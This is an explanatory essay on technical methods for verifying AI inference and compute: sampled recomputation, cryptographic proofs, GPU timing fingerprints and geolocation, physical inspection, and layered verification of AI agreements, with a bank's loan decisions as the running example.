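Critics can reasonably object that exact recomputation is slow and hard to maintain. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite an expert's warning that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of settings to record, including driver versions, the state of caches and the order of requests, and describes them as necessary but not sufficient for an exact match. In Cankaya's tests, switching between two versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

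Cankaya addresses the speed problem by recomputing only a random sample. Cankaya estimates that a service handling about 2 trillion tokens a day would need 3 to 275 server CPUs, multiplied by at least ten to account for imitating a GPU. The upper figure assumes that the CPUs run at full speed. At the 60% utilisation used for the lower figure, it would be about 457, so multiplying by ten gives a range of roughly 30 to 4,600 CPUs. The expert's factor of 10,000 was for emulating a chip, while Cankaya's program reproduces only the rounding, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. But the factor of ten is a guess, and nobody has yet optimised the program.

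On upkeep, Cankaya replies that most of the settings stay fixed while a service runs, and that an auditor can avoid emulation by using the same type of GPU. This is persuasive for a bank that runs one model on one type of server, but less so for a large provider that updates its software every week, because an auditor who arrives a year later needs a working copy of the version that was running at the time.

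### How many entries to recompute

Suppose 1% of the entries in a large log are false and the auditor recomputes 300 chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of being true, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

or about 95%. The size of the log hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Cankaya gives figures for other cases:

| Entries recomputed | Chance of finding a false one if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
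|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The odds are slightly better in a small log. If the bank made 900 decisions in March and falsified nine, a sample of 300 would have about a 97.5% chance of including at least one of them. But if the bank falsified only the refusal in dispute, the sample would include it only a third of the time. Sampling detects repeated falsification more reliably than a single false entry, so the auditor should always recompute the disputed entry as well.

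The auditor must choose the sample after the bank has committed to its log, or the bank could falsify only the entries that nobody will check. An auditor who samples whole batches is also less likely to detect false entries if they are clustered. Cankaya's cheapest plan recomputes 50 batches of 64 requests each and counts them as 3,200 samples, which would give a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of entries were false. That figure assumes the false entries are scattered. If the operator falsifies whole batches, the auditor has only 50 independent samples, and the chance falls to about 5%.

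Faults can also make true entries fail to match. If this happened to one true entry in a thousand, a sample of 300 from a log with no false entries would produce at least one mismatch about 26% of the time. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to measure typical faults in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show, without anyone rerunning the model, that a stated model produced an output. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as a Merkle root. When the model answers, the provider turns every step of the computation into equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The auditor's software tests the equations at points the provider could not choose. If a step were wrong, the proof would almost certainly fail. The auditor does not need to have the weights or trust the provider's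 machine.

The cost of proving a model's output has fallen a lot. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a model with 32 billion parameters for a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own software. That is a lot of extra computation for a chatbot with millions of users, but proving the bank's 900 decisions in March would take about 23 hours on one GPU and cost about $58, if no application were longer than 4,096 tokens. Each proof is about 135 MiB, and the auditor can check it in 19 seconds on one CPU core.

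The system is meant for models with public weights. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which the bank would reach in less than two years. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens a second on one H100, but by default each proof covers only one output token, which might be enough for a one-word decision. *FlashProve-Next* puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary service needs to process the same input.

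A large provider can prove a random sample of its answers instead of all of them. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, out of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day even with an older, slower system. If none failed, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's answers were false.

A harder problem is that both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while most services use floating-point arithmetic. On a standard text, the most likely next token in Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary model's at only 86.3% of positions. Two other models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the answers may be about as good even though they differ. The bank would have to make its decisions with the whole-number version, or it might be unable to prove an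 honest refusal.

*FlashProve-Next* avoids this by proving randomly chosen parts of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. Its default settings can accept a reply in which just under half the tokens break the model's sampling rule. These settings would expose a bank that had switched to a cheaper model, but they could accept a long letter in which the bank had changed only the word "approved" to "refused". Lowering the limit on rule-breaking tokens from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073.

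With any of these proofs, the auditor still relies on the cryptography and on the software that checks the proof. The proof also doesn't show when or where the computation ran, or whether it used the application the customer sent.

### Identifying a GPU by its timing

A GPU contains many small processors, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each part of the chip's memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses this pattern to recognise a rented GPU without its maker's key. The customer runs a small program that times the memory reads, keeps a summary of the results, and later runs the program again to compare the patterns. The method needs no special hardware, and one measurement of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds.

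One GPU's pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy use. The researchers could also tell two GPUs apart every time, but these were different products with different numbers of processors. They relied on earlier research, not their own tests, for two GPUs of the same model. The evidence is therefore weaker for catching a provider that swaps one H100 for another. It is quite good for catching one that rents out a cheaper model, because different models have visibly different layouts. On a B200, for example, the processors fall into two equal groups, and reading memory from the other group's half takes 30 clock cycles longer.

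In June 2026 the researchers also checked where a B200 server was. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time a reply takes sets a limit on distance:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

Worldwide, 169 probes got a reply from the server. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the server within 79 km of that probe. The researchers discarded one probe's result because the reply time was impossible for the probe's registered location. Combining the limits from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed site in Bulgaria and ruled out all 11 false sites they tried. An earlier attempt with 30 reference points had failed to rule out Reykjavik. Precision depends on having probes nearby, and a 44 km limit can't distinguish a guarded data centre from a workshop in the same town.

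A host can delay its replies but can't make them arrive sooner than the signal can travel. But a relay at the claimed site could answer the probes while the GPU sits elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the relay could not reproduce the GPU's memory pattern. This only partly answers the problem, because their probes timed a network port on the host, not the GPU. They also say the method is not tamper-proof and doesn't show which firmware is running. The loan auditor can't use it to find out which model made the decision.

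### Inspecting machines and parts

Inspectors can look for things that no software would report, such as an extra chip on a board or a cable that bypasses a tap. They need access to the building, a list of the parts that should be there and good samples for comparison. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning monitoring devices, dismantling a random sample of them, and overseeing their manufacture and assembly. They also propose tracking AI chips from factory to destruction and checking the location and owner of a random sample, so that nobody can assemble a large secret data centre. To prevent inspectors from stealing secrets, the operator's staff can accompany them throughout, as happens in nuclear arms control.

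The sampling arithmetic also applies to machines, but taking a chip apart usually destroys it. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, so taking apart 300 would cost $9 million, plus the inspectors' pay. The inspectors might still miss sabotage. Cankaya mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore advises each side to distrust any processor it didn't make itself, even after an inspection, and to use inspectors mainly for simple parts such as glass splitters. An inspection's result also stops being reliable once the inspectors leave, unless guards, cameras or seals protect the machine.

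### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can prove | Whom or what the auditor still trusts | Before or after a workload runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Which measured software a genuine machine loaded | The chip's maker, the verifier and whoever guards the machine | Before, through the scheduler or key release |
| Recorded traffic and recomputation | What crossed the cables, and whether the stated model gives the recorded output | The taps, the guards and the auditor's own computers | After |
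| Cryptographic proof | That a committed model gives this output for this input | The cryptography and the checking software | After the run, but it can hold back the result |
| Timing and layout tests | The type of GPU, its rough location and perhaps its identity | The host not to fake the measurements, and honest probes nearby | Before, and again during use |
| Physical inspection | That the parts match the list and show no visible tampering | The inspectors, their samples and the guards | Before, and at intervals afterwards |

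Only attestation can check a machine's software before each workload and stop the workload if the check fails. Recomputation and proofs provide more evidence about the decision itself, but only after it has been made. A bank could wait a minute and a half for a proof before sending a refusal letter. By then the server would already have read the applicant's data, so a proof can't replace a check that keeps the data off an altered machine.

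### Using several methods together

Baker and colleagues propose six layers for checking an international agreement on AI: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect a violation without the others, so a violation escapes only if every layer misses it, and the weakest-link argument does not apply. If taps had a 20% chance of missing a particular violation and whistleblowers had a 50% chance, the chance that both would miss it would be 10%, provided the failures were independent. But if the same corrupt official chose the guards and silenced the staff, both layers could fail together.

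The layers also cover different gaps. Taps can't monitor an undeclared data centre, but an employee or an intelligence agency might reveal it. Sensors give only rough estimates, so they could miss a small amount of hidden work. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until they have had much more research and testing, while the layers that depend on people could start sooner.

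Cankaya advises researchers to put very little effort into processors that both sides can trust, because three decades of attempts in nuclear arms control produced only extremely simple ones. Baker and colleagues agree that the difficulties are severe but keep the chips as one layer of verification, because nothing else shows so directly what a chip is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could restrict a workload before it runs, either by working only with a valid licence or by limiting how many chips can be connected. Such controls again require rival states to trust the chip maker, which they wanted to avoid, and would let whoever issues the licences switch off a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

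To settle complaints about small loans, a bank could use simpler checks than an isolated room with three clusters. It could use attestation to keep loan work off altered servers, and record the settings needed for an exact rerun. Each year, the regulator could use its own computers to recompute 300 random decisions and every disputed one. If the bank refused to show the regulator its model, it could instead offer a proof that hides the weights. Either way, the regulator would have evidence about those decisions that didn't depend on the bank's chips.
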